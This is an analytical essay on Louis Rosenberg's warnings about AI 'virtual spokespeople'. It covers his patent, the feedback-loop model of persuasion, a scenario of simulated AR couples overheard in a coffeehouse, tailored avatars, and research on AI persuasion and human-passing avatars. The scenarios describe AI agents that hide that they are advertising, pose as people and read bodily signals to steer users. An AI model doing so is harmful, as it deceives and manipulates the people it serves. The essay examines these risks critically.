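# Louis Rosenberg's warnings about virtual spokespeople

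## Who Louis Rosenberg is and what he means by a virtual spokesperson

Louis Rosenberg is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who built one of the first augmented reality (AR) systems and now runs Unanimous AI. AR adds computer-generated sights and sounds to a person's perception of the real world. Since 2021, Rosenberg has warned that advertisers and governments will persuade individuals to buy things and adopt beliefs by using AI-driven characters that pass for people. He calls such a character a virtual spokesperson (VSP). He first expected these characters to appear in virtual worlds, and now also expects them in glasses and earbuds.

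### His career and his interests

Rosenberg began as a researcher at Stanford and the Air Force Research Laboratory, where his Virtual Fixtures platform (1991–1994) let a user handle real and virtual objects in one space. His author page at the technology news site VentureBeat, *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I*, credits him with the first functional augmented reality system. He also studied when the brain accepts a virtual object as part of the real surroundings. In the book chapter *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2025), he recalls that a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the illusion. Picture quality mattered much less than agreement between the senses. Furniture in a dark room, for example, seems perfectly real unless someone's leg passes through it. If the same is true of simulated people, they could fool someone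 without looking flawless.

Rosenberg points out in *Regulation of the Metaverse* (2022) that Virtual Fixtures also tracked users' hands as they reached for real objects. An AR system has to track its user closely to work, so the surveillance he now worries about has been part of the technology from the start.

He founded Immersion Corporation, an early virtual reality company, in 1993, the augmented reality company Outland Research in 2004, and Unanimous AI in 2014. He has been a tenured professor at California State University and has more than 300 patents in virtual and augmented reality, AI and touch technology. *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023) lists his affiliations as Unanimous AI and the Responsible Metaverse Alliance in Sydney.

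So Rosenberg has a financial stake in the subject, though his interests conflict. As an inventor with AR patents, he could profit if AR spreads. His company, Unanimous AI, develops "human swarming", a way of linking people so that they think better as a group. Nikola Danaylov (2015), in *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*, reported Rosenberg's belief that it might give humanity more time against software-based AI. Public alarm about AI suits a company with that pitch, though neither interest shows whether the alarm is justified.

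### Spokespeople and product placements

Rosenberg usually introduces the virtual spokesperson (VSP) together with the virtual product placement (VPP). He defines both most clearly in a Big Think essay on rights in the metaverse, his collective term for virtual and augmented worlds that people experience from the inside. A VPP is a simulated product, service or activity injected into such a world for a paying sponsor and made to look like a natural part of the surroundings. A VSP is a simulated person or other character, injected in the same way, that speaks the sponsor's message and often draws the user into conversation.

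He gives the example of a busy street. A user profiled as a casual athlete sees a passer-by carrying a particular brand of sports drink. A teenager on the same pavement sees people in trendy clothes eating a certain fast food, and a small child sees an oversized action figure waving at them. Each may assume everyone else sees the same things.

The passer-by with the sports drink is a simulated person, but Rosenberg counts the encounter as a product placement because a character must speak to be a virtual spokesperson (VSP). It is less clear whether the character must speak *to* the target. In the augmented reality chapter, Rosenberg defines VSPs as characters that engage the user in interactive conversation, but a few pages later he applies the term to a simulated couple whom the user only overhears. The Big Think definition is better because the word "often" lets it cover both cases.

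A VSP does not need a headset either. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), a workshop paper, Rosenberg sorts conversational systems by how embodied they are. Text-only systems are chatbots, and speaking ones are virtual agents. A system that also has a convincing face is a virtual human, or a virtual spokesperson when it represents the interests of a third party, such as a company or a state.

### From a proposal to a warning

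Rosenberg had designed a character of this kind years before he warned about them. He filed a provisional patent application on "conversational advertising" on 10 June 2005 and a full application on 31 March 2006, with Outland Research as the owner. *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (2006) starts from the advertiser's complaint that viewers skip commercials, mute them or leave the room, so sponsors pay for programmes without knowing whether anybody took in the message. Rosenberg's remedy, set out in the first claim, is an automated agent that discusses a product with the viewer while the system measures how much the viewer takes part. Viewers earn reward units for participating, which they can spend on films, music or television.

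The system could count minutes, words spoken or questions asked. It could also check that the viewer's answers make sense. A viewer who replies "yes" when the agent asks for a favourite car colour is probably not listening, so the reward clock slows or stops.

Rosenberg also has the agent adapt to its audience in the longer description, which goes beyond the claims. The stored profile might include income, political affiliation, intelligence level and known medical conditions. A car buyer in Florida hears about the air conditioning, and one in Canada hears about handling in snow. An elderly man from rural Texas gets a slow male voice with a Texas accent. The system could also note which look, accent, tone or "conversing strategy" keeps a user talking, and use it more often in later conversations with that user. Cameras could detect smiles, nods and eye movements.

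The application contains nearly every element of Rosenberg's later warning, but no warning. It differs from the later scenarios in two respects. First, the user knows that the agent is advertising, can see the likely reward before agreeing to talk, and can leave by saying "End Conversation". Second, the system measures attention, whereas the spokespeople in the later papers are meant to change the user's mind.

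Rosenberg has since cited the application in papers that warn against the practice. In the augmented reality chapter, he cites it in a sentence calling for regulation of conversational advertising, without mentioning that he had once proposed the practice himself. This history may be a reason to trust him, since he knows how an engineer would build such an agent, but he would have been more candid if he had mentioned his own proposal.

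By the 2010s Rosenberg had become a critic of the technology. His list of *Writings* includes a short film about human manipulation (*Lab Rats*, 2010) and a graphic novel in which an AI-powered metaverse destroys humanity (*UPGRADE*, 2012). In April 2016 he published an essay titled "AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity" in the online magazine Futurism.

Rosenberg's metaverse essays began when Facebook, soon to be Meta, invested in the idea. Mark Zuckerberg published a founder's letter about it on 28 October 2021. Nine days later, Big Think published *Metaverse*, in which Rosenberg argued that AR could make the divisions of social media far worse. By March 2022 he had turned to artificial people, and in *Regulation of the Metaverse* he described computer-generated personas that would read a user's face and voice and "pitch you more skillfully than any used-car salesman".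 He had not yet settled on a name for them. The paper uses "simulated personas" and "SimGens", while VentureBeat's *XR pioneer calls for metaverse regulation* (2022), an account of his views from the same month, uses "simulated spokespeople". By December he was speaking of "virtual spokespeople" in an interview with Guernsey's data protection authority, ODPA's *Real guardrails in immersive technologies* (2022).

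ChatGPT arrived late that year and could hold a conversation, which had been the weakest part of the technology Rosenberg described. *The Manipulation Problem* describes a spokesperson that needs only a webcam, a synthetic voice and a face on a screen, rather than an immersive world. For the longer 2023 paper, Rosenberg asked ChatGPT how to persuade people to buy a Tesla Model 3. It listed the car's features, the fuel savings and the charging network, much as a brochure would. The test showed that ChatGPT could write fluently, but it showed little about how well it could persuade. Rosenberg noted that the system had no data about any particular buyer, and he expected that to change soon.

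In Rosenberg's latest writing, the virtual spokesperson speaks through wearable devices. The augmented reality chapter, written for a 2025 book, concerns glasses and earbuds with AI models that take in live video and sound. In *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* (2026), he adds pendants and argues that people should stop thinking of AI as a tool. A bicycle turns the rider's effort into more speed, and the rider steers. A device that whispers advice all day also influences its wearer, who cannot easily tell whether the advice serves them or a sponsor.

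This last move changes the threat more than the earlier ones did. The 2022 persona was a stranger who approached the user in a virtual street, while the 2026 voice belongs to an assistant that the user pays for every month and has good reason to trust, because most of what it provides is useful. The core idea has hardly changed since 2005. A sponsor pays for an agent to talk to the user, and a machine monitors the user and adapts.

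Rosenberg has been much less consistent about where this will happen. In 2022 he cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a quarter of consumers would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. In the augmented reality chapter he hardly uses the word "metaverse" anymore.

### The thermostat

To explain the danger to policymakers, Rosenberg borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. In his example of home heating, the *goal* is the temperature the homeowner sets, and the *sensor* is a thermometer. The *controller* is the thermostat, which compares the reading with the goal and switches the heater on or off. The *system* under control is the house.

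Write *r* for the goal and *y* for the reading. The controller works on the difference between them, the error:

*e* = *r* − *y*

If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees and the heater runs. The heater stops when the error reaches zero. The room then cools, the thermometer registers the drop, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a feedback loop. It requires steady temperature readings and a working heater, but no model of how the house heats and cools.

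In Rosenberg's version, a person takes the place of the house. The goal becomes what he calls an influence objective, for instance that this user should walk into a certain shop and buy a certain product. The sensors are the cameras, microphones and location trackers in the user's devices, perhaps with eye trackers and heart-rate monitors. An AI model uses their signals to continually estimate what the user is doing and feeling. The controller is a generative AI system. Instead of a heater, it controls the sights and sounds that reach the user, including whatever a simulated character says next.

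Rosenberg gives the name "AI manipulation problem" to the risk that arises when such a system runs through four steps:

1. It directs some influence at an individual user.
2. It senses the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats the first three steps until it gets as close to the objective as it can.

As Rosenberg remarks in the workshop paper, people usually just call this a conversation.

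The analogy shows why no single message has to be very persuasive, since a loop can start with a poor guess and improve on it. But it makes the machine seem more capable than it is in at least two ways. A thermostat can measure the temperature it controls, but no instrument measures belief directly. Wide pupils may mean interest in the car or alarm at its price. Also, a heater always makes a room warmer, whereas an argument can put people off. A controller that misjudges the direction of its effect will drive the system away from the goal.

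Part of Rosenberg's answer is a second, slower loop. In the workshop paper, he expects platforms to store the results of every conversation and learn whether a given user is more easily persuaded by facts, emotional appeals or "playing on their insecurities". With enough recorded purchases, a platform could also learn what a wide pupil means in a particular customer. That seems plausible for things people buy often, but it is harder to see how it would work for a car or a vote.

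### Buckshot and heat-seeking missiles

Advertisers on social media already track people and choose messages to suit them. Rosenberg argues that the loop adds the ability to change a message while the person is still taking it in. In his account, print, radio and television sent messages one way. Social media made communication two-way, which let platforms profile their users and target groups of them. Only immersive and conversational media let the message change as it is received, because they are two-way in real time. In the workshop paper, he compares influence campaigns on social media to "buckshot" fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles" that correct their course towards one individual.

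This contrast is slightly overstated, because social media platforms also run feedback loops. They record what a person clicks and choose the next advertisement accordingly. But they respond more slowly and choose among ready-made messages, whereas a conversational agent composes a new one in reply to the last thing the person said. Whether this is a difference in kind or a large difference in degree depends on how much the speed and tailoring add.

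Rosenberg also has to explain why a machine that does this is worse than a good human salesperson, who reads faces and constantly adjusts their pitch. He replies that software can detect expressions too brief for a human to notice and faint changes in the colour of a face, and that it can draw on personal data and training in sales tactics. He also cites DeepNash, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego. This example is weak support, because Stratego has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a sales conversation has neither. His point about memory, from the augmented reality chapter, is stronger. A platform can show a customer a new face every time, so that each spokesperson seems like a stranger, and still use its record of everything that worked on that customer before.

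Rosenberg's warnings involve two separate worries, disguise and adaptation. A virtual product placement can be perfectly disguised without adapting to anyone's reactions, while the agent in the 2005 application adapted but didn't hide what it was. The virtual spokesperson in Rosenberg's mature account does both, and each worry needs different evidence. Disguise matters if people fail to recognise the character as an advertisement and so lower their guard. The missile comparison depends on whether an agent that adapts in mid-conversation persuades people better than a single well-chosen message would. Neither of the 2023 papers contains an experiment on that.

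## The simulated couple at the next table

Rosenberg's coffeehouse scenario combines disguise with adaptation, and the target never talks with the characters who are trying to persuade him. He describes it in the longer 2023 paper, about persuasion in the metaverse, and again with changes in the augmented reality chapter, which went online in January 2026.

### How the scenario runs

In the later version, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AR glasses. A sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him.

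1. The system tracks where he is looking. While he glances elsewhere, it adds a photorealistic couple at a nearby table.
2. The couple chat casually, within his earshot.
3. The system works out whether he is listening by matching his reactions to their remarks. He might smile slightly at a joke, or his pupils might shrink at something provocative.
4. Once he is listening, the couple start to say how happy they are with a car they recently bought.
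5. The system steers the conversation by his reactions. If he becomes more attentive when they mention the engine, they go on to performance. If his attention fades while they discuss the sound system, they drop it.

The man believes he is overhearing other customers. Rosenberg describes him as an unwilling participant in the conversation, contributing through physical reactions he isn't aware of. A simulated spokesperson could then approach him and continue the pitch directly.

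The 2023 version takes place in "a coffeehouse in the metaverse". The system designs the couple for the target, choosing the age, ethnicity, clothing, hair and way of speaking most likely to persuade him. The couple neither wait for him to look away nor check that he is listening. This version also relies more on emotion. If his pupils widen when the couple mention the car's horsepower, they say more about performance, and if his blood pressure rises when they mention self-driving, they avoid the topic. The later version lists more bodily signals, but its engine and sound-system examples depend only on whether the man is paying attention, which is easier to detect than what he feels.

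However, the trick is much harder in a real coffeehouse than in a virtual world, where the software draws every customer and can easily add two more. The glasses must put believable people among real ones. The couple must also pass for human, the sensors must show how the man is reacting, and the platform must be willing to sell this kind of access.

### Putting a person in a real room

Rosenberg's argument that glasses could do this relies on distal attribution, psychologists' term for the brain's habit of assigning a sensation to something in the outside world. When a hiker's stick sinks into mud, the nerves that fire are in the hand and arm, but the hiker perceives soft ground a step ahead. Rosenberg argues that the brain will likewise place a virtual object in the room if the cues agree, which is why a 70-millisecond delay could spoil his early experiments.

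He draws four requirements from that work. A virtual object must hold its position in three dimensions, and users must be able to interact naturally with both it and the real things around it. Real and virtual objects must affect each other as people expect. Sight, sound, touch and the sense of where one's body is must stay synchronised. In his example, the software stops a virtual book at the surface of a real desk while the user's hand continues downward. What the user sees then no longer matches what the hand feels, and the illusion may fail.

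A simulated couple at another table avoids much of this difficulty. People don't normally touch strangers in a coffeehouse, so the system doesn't need to simulate touch, and the limit Rosenberg found for objects people handled has little bearing on the couple. Rosenberg does not make this point, though it is probably the best technical argument for his scenario.

The couple would still need shadows on the real table, lighting that matches the room and voices with the right echo. Other people would be a bigger problem. A waiter might walk through the woman's chair, or a real customer might sit down in it. A friend who joins the man would see an empty table, unless the friend wore similar glasses and the platform showed both of them the couple. The system could choose a quiet corner and make the couple leave when somebody approaches, but the couple might then have very little time to talk about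 the car.

Rosenberg names the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 as the first consumer products to achieve true augmented reality. Both headsets cover the eyes and show the room through cameras. The software controls the whole picture, which helps the illusion, but few people would wear one to a coffeehouse. The Vision Pro cost $3,499 when Apple launched it in February 2024. Clear lenses are more practical. However, they can add light to a scene but cannot easily block it, so a real chair tends to show through a virtual person.

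The electronic glasses people wear in public are mostly smart glasses such as Meta's Ray-Bans, and Rosenberg says smart glasses only annotate the view. Meta added a small screen to one model in September 2025, but the screen sits in front of one eye and is much better for showing messages and maps than a life-sized simulated couple.

Rosenberg also predicts that AR devices could replace the phone as people's main digital interface within five years. The chapter's latest product news is from December 2024, so his forecast runs to about 2030. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Bans with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, after about two million in 2023 and 2024 together. But phone makers sell more than a billion handsets a year, and most of those glasses have no display. The forecast looks more plausible for devices that talk to the wearer than for ones that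 show simulated people in the room.

### Passing for human

Language models can already pass for people in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), questioners tried to tell a machine from a real person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, about 23% of the time. A language model can therefore write a convincing script for the couple.

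A live face is harder to simulate. The most relevant evidence concerns Griffin, a model that the San Francisco avatar company Tavus announced on 1 October 2026. Most earlier avatars passed a transcript of the user's speech to a language model, then generated a voice and a face for the reply. Griffin takes in and produces sound and video at the same time, so it can nod or interrupt while the other person is talking. Tavus reports in *Griffin* that after a one-minute video call, 48% of participants thought they had talked with a real human. Earlier systems had reached at most 2%.

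Sina's Chinese-language news report *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026) describes how Tavus tested Griffin. Tavus recruited participants through an independent research platform and told them only that they would have a video call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they rated the other person in several ways. Only in the last question did Tavus ask whether they had suspected that the other party wasn't real. Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin, 26 took it for a person, compared with 1 of 41 for Tavus's previous system. Those who were fooled were nearly as confident (79% on average) as those who were not (81%).

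With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be between about 35% and 61%. Tavus did not include calls with real people for comparison, so we can't tell how often participants would have doubted a human stranger. Lyon (2026), in *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears*, reported that users of the social network X had attached a note to Tavus's announcement saying the test followed no "standard protocol".

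These participants expected a person, unlike judges in a normal Turing test, who know that one of the parties may be a machine. That makes the test an easy one for Griffin, but also a fairly good match for the coffeehouse, where the man has no reason to be suspicious either. On these numbers, about half of such men would notice something wrong. Most of the participants who became suspicious did so within 20 seconds, so a longer call might not reveal many more avatars, but one minute is too short to tell.

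The couple would have one advantage over Griffin, because the system can write both sides of their conversation in advance. Griffin has to answer a real person, and it responds slowly. *VideoFDB*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tests AI systems on two-way conversation in sound and video. Sina reports that Griffin scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own behaviour, close to the 3.92 of real people, but its median response took almost 1.9 seconds, about twice as long as a person's.

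Such delays matter a great deal in direct conversation, but a two-second pause before the couple change the subject would look natural. Anam, a rival avatar company, cites a blind study of 178 people in which responsiveness predicted users' experience better than visual quality did. This fits Rosenberg's view that fidelity is not the main thing, although enjoying a conversation with an avatar is different from mistaking it for a person.

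People expect a flat and slightly blurred face on a video call, but the coffeehouse couple would have whole bodies and would sit beside real people in the same light. Griffin generates a face, body and background on a screen, where nothing has to line up with the viewer's surroundings.

The announcement alarmed the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who predicted in Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026) that scams would cost people their savings and that society would become less able to tell reality from fantasy. He could not think of a legitimate situation in which an avatar should be indistinguishable from a person. He also quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people" would let powerful companies and governments control the public's attention. Rosenberg has a similar fear. But Seth was mainly arguing about what would happen if avatars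 became indistinguishable from people, and slightly more than half of Tavus's participants could still tell the difference.

Tavus has so far given Griffin only to a small group of testers. According to Sina, the company explained that the qualities that make the model natural also make it easy to mistake for a person, and said it is working on a way to disclose that the speaker is an AI.

Other avatars have made viewers uneasy. Nuance Labs, another avatar company, released one called Emma on 9 November 2026, with a face and voice licensed from the actor Courtney Goffney. When a user asked Emma to say the letter A 100 times, its eyes twisted and its voice shifted abruptly between a growl and a squeal. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, describes showing the video to her son, who wanted it off within 20 seconds. Even Tavus acknowledges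 in *Interactive avatars* that near-human realism can cause discomfort and distrust.

Still, Emma is weak evidence against Rosenberg. Its users knew it was artificial and enjoyed trying to break it, while a man eavesdropping on the couple can't easily test them. The unease didn't keep people away either. According to Nuance Labs, users had more than a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in the first two weeks.

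### Reading the listener

Rosenberg's account of the sensors is less convincing. In the 2023 paper, he treats fleeting "micro-expressions" and changes in facial blood flow, which software can detect, as signs of emotion, including emotions people did not mean to show. He adds vital signs measured by earbuds.

However, a system can detect a facial movement and still misinterpret it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that facial movements alone are an unreliable guide to emotion. Angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. A faster camera doesn't solve this problem, because a scowl that lasts a twentieth of a second is just as ambiguous as a long one.

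Some later work supports Rosenberg more. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of occasion in different parts of the world. Faces therefore do carry information on average, but that average doesn't reliably show what one man thinks of a car's sound system.

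Pupil size and blood pressure are also ambiguous signals. In Rosenberg's 2023 version, the man's pupils widen when something interests him, while in the later chapter they shrink when he hears something provocative. Pupils also widen with mental effort and respond to light, including light from the glasses. Rosenberg treats a rise in blood pressure as a reason to change the subject, but it could equally mean that the man is excited about self-driving cars.

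The check on whether the man is listening is more promising. His gaze alone would not reveal much, since a polite eavesdropper looks somewhere else. But the system has a record of when the couple tell a joke, so it can look for a smile just afterwards and repeat the test several times. This requires no theory of emotion, but it does require sensors pointed at his face. The Quest 3 has no eye tracker. The Vision Pro has one, but Apple does not let apps see where the user is looking until the user selects something.

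Companies already sell software for this kind of reading. Tavus markets a model called Raven, which it says turns expression, tone, gaze and emotion into signals for an avatar, using information less than 300 milliseconds old. In the part of NVIDIA's benchmark that tests understanding of the other speaker, Sina reports that humans scored 4.20 and Griffin 3.73, while OpenAI's gpt-realtime and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live both scored below 3. These results don't support the idea that software already reads people better than people do, though the benchmark covers ordinary cues such as pauses and averted eyes, not pupils or blood flow.

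### Selling access to the man in the coffeehouse

Rosenberg's warning in the chapter applies "if the industry adopts an advertising business model" for AI-powered AR devices. Meta, which already earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, has an obvious motive to do so. Apple has less reason to, because it makes most of its money from devices. An elaborate advertisement for a car might also be profitable, since a single sale is worth thousands of dollars.

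But the platform would take a considerable risk. A customer who discovered that the friendly couple were an advertisement might stop trusting everyone he saw through the glasses, and might stop wearing them. If the practice became well known, other users would grow suspicious of strangers discussing their cars, and the disguise would be much less effective. Smart glasses already include speakers and an AI assistant, so a sponsor could instead have the assistant recommend the product, which costs far less than producing two convincing people at a table.

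## The salesperson designed for one customer

In one of Rosenberg's main scenarios, a virtual spokesperson talks directly to a customer, and the platform chooses its face, voice, age and small talk for that person. Rosenberg calls this an intellimorphic avatar. It can change its hair, clothes, accent and mannerisms to suit the customer, using records of earlier conversations and the customer's reactions in the current one.

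The short film *Privacy Lost* (2023), which aimed to warn policymakers about AI-powered glasses, shows how this might work. A family wearing such glasses sits in a restaurant. The husband, wife and son each see a different server, designed to appeal to that person. The server reads their faces and talks each of them into ordering more.

Disguise matters less here than in the coffeehouse. The family presumably know that the server is artificial and works for the restaurant, but they may not know that it looks different to each of them. At a shared table, one remark about the waiter's beard could reveal this. A customer shopping alone would have no companion to reveal the difference.

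Rosenberg says that selling people a more expensive dinner is no threat to society, but he worries that governments and propagandists will use the same methods.

### Who knows more

Rosenberg lists seven ways such a conversation is unequal. Several concern what information each side has about the other. The agent may have data on the customer's age, interests and politics, a record of which tactics worked before, and a live estimate of the customer's mood. The customer knows nothing about the agent and can learn nothing from its face, because the system generates every smile for its effect on the customer.

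The other asymmetries Rosenberg describes concern the argument itself. The agent can draw on far more information than a customer could check during the conversation. It may also be trained in sales and negotiation, and he expects it to eventually reason better than the customer. He fears that people will then defer to it instead of thinking for themselves.

Rosenberg overstates his case when he says that several of these imbalances have no equivalent between humans. A car dealer also knows more about cars than most buyers, has practised closing a sale, and smiles whether or not he likes the customer. The agent's memory is more plausibly new, since rival dealers rarely share notes on a customer.

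Customers could also use their own AI assistants to check the agent's claims. That would leave them at much less of a disadvantage, unless advertisers also fund those assistants.

### The assistant that also promotes

Rosenberg calls such an assistant an electronic life facilitator, or ELF. He pictures a cute creature that hovers at its owner's shoulder, whispers advice and flies ahead to point things out. In an essay for VentureBeat, he describes it as a mix of friend, adviser and therapist, and suggests that it could be "the most subtle form of coercion" in the metaverse.

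A virtual spokesperson posing as a stranger loses much of its advantage once the customer realises it is advertising. The owner of an ELF already knows that it is artificial and wants its company, and the ELF's honest advice makes its paid advice more believable.

Unlike a stranger, who can disappear after a bad recommendation, the company behind the ELF may lose the owner's trust and his subscription if the assistant keeps recommending bad products. A sensible company would therefore promote products that are about as good as their rivals, and the owner might never notice the promotion.

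The closest experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), used a text chatbot. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, and secretly treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine placed the sponsored books near the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, the share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote them, 61.2% of participants chose one.

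Only 22% of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told some chatbots to hide their intentions, even fewer participants noticed anything, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so hiding the intentions removed more than half of the increase that persuasion had produced.

These are large effects, and the participants had no history with the chatbot that might have built trust. But 61% to 70% of each group gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates across groups as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that few participants felt strongly about any of the books, which would also have made them easy to steer. Someone buying a car would probably resist more.

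### Borrowing the customer's face

Rosenberg warns that advertisers could blend some of the customer's own features into the avatar's face. He calls this "familial mirroring" because he thinks it exploits the trust people place in their relatives. In the longer 2023 paper, he cites Stanford research in which voters didn't notice their own features in a politician's face, but were 20% more likely to vote for that politician.

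The research is Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues' *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008). The researchers used morphing software to blend politicians' faces with those of more than 1,000 American voters, in three experiments:

- Shortly before Florida's 2006 election for governor, a national sample saw pictures of Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, whom most of them did not know well. They preferred the candidate who had some of their own features.
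- A week before the 2004 presidential election, voters saw George W. Bush and John Kerry. The blending swayed independents and weak partisans but had no effect on strong partisans.
- An experiment with possible candidates for 2008 compared the effect of a similar face with that of shared party and policy views. Party and policy mattered much more, and the face helped mainly when the candidate was unfamiliar.

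The effect is real, but it varied too much with the voter and the candidate for 20% to be a fair summary. The figure is also ambiguous, because if half of voters already favour a candidate, "20% more likely" could mean that 60% or 70% now do. Rosenberg drops the number in the later augmented reality chapter and says only that blending can significantly increase trust. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a commentary on the study, stresses that a candidate's appearance has limited influence.

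Still, the Florida result may fit Rosenberg's case better than the presidential results do. A virtual salesperson is always unfamiliar, and most customers aren't loyal to a brand of car the way voters are to a party. But customers do have a budget and some idea of what they need, which may matter more than the salesperson's face, just as policy mattered more than the candidate's. The experiments also used still pictures and asked people about candidates, whereas a virtual salesperson would talk with customers to sell them something.

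### Does tailoring the argument work?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports an experiment that compared conversation with a fixed message. The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model by text for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

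Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation with the same model was more persuasive than the message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, or about three points on the scale. This supports Rosenberg's view that two-way media are more powerful. But a nine-minute conversation contains much more material than 200 words, so the model's ability to respond may explain only part of the gain.

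The results on personalisation are much less favourable to him. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained some on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which rely more on the listener's own values and experiences, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

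Rosenberg could reply that a platform would know far more about its customers, including what they had bought and which tactics had worked on them. Live readings of the body might also make an agent more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 people rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, although it also had extra instructions to adapt its tone. But even an agent with no profile can respond to whatever the customer says. If those responses account for most of its persuasiveness, a virtual salesperson needs much less surveillance than Rosenberg supposes.

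### AI against expert persuaders

Rosenberg also expects these agents to outdo human salespeople. AI has already beaten skilled human persuaders in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the three experiments that measured opinions on British policy, AI moved people about 13 points towards its position compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

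The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply, with a delay of 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This fits one of Rosenberg's asymmetries. In the augmented reality chapter, he warns that an agent could use an "overwhelming barrage of factual information" to seem like an expert. The facts don't need to be right, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

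The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. That is a serious limitation for anyone trying to change a country's politics with one conversation, but it matters less to a salesperson, who only has to keep the customer convinced until the purchase.

But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the AI models and approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and that facts about an issue did little to make people sign a petition. The fourth expert experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI focused this time on what a donation would achieve. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was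 detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Evidence from selling is more mixed. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of an AI sales agent, cites a Chinese-language test of 15 models on simulated customers. The best models matched junior to intermediate salespeople but not experts. The study also cites a field experiment, described in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), that involved 44,000 customers of an online retailer in autumn 2023. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with no such service. Returns and ratings didn't get worse, so the chatbot may have sold more mainly by being useful.

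### From text to a talking face

A speaking avatar would lose some of the speed that helped AI beat the debaters. In text, the AI's average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second. Spoken at a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, it would take two minutes, and few customers would listen to a salesperson for that long without interrupting.

The slowed-down chatbot is a poor guide to how well a speaking avatar would persuade, however. It wrote 50 words every 92 seconds, or about 33 words a minute. An avatar could speak more than four times as fast, so it would probably persuade better. But human salespeople can also talk much faster than they type, so the avatar's lead over them might still shrink.

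A voice and a face may make an artificial agent more persuasive. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All the agents had the same facts about packaging. Participants then chose between pairs of products in a simulated shop. Out of four choices, those who had talked to an avatar picked the sustainable product 0.4 to 0.6 more times on average than those who had used the chatbot, which did no better than no conversation.

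This is the best evidence so far that Rosenberg's spokespeople might persuade better than chatbots. It is limited because nobody bought anything, the avatars didn't increase willingness to donate, and the design can't separate the effects of the voice and the face. It also gives little support for choosing a special face for each customer. The unnamed woman influenced product choices about as much as the film star and the whale did, although the researchers didn't match any avatar to an individual participant.

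*Future You* (2025) tailored the character much further. Participants talked to an AI version of their older selves by text, by voice or through an avatar animated from an aged portrait of their own face. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that the main effects were similar in all three versions. The aim was to make people feel closer to their future selves, so the result is limited evidence about sales, but it's a reason not to assume that a more lifelike character always has more influence.

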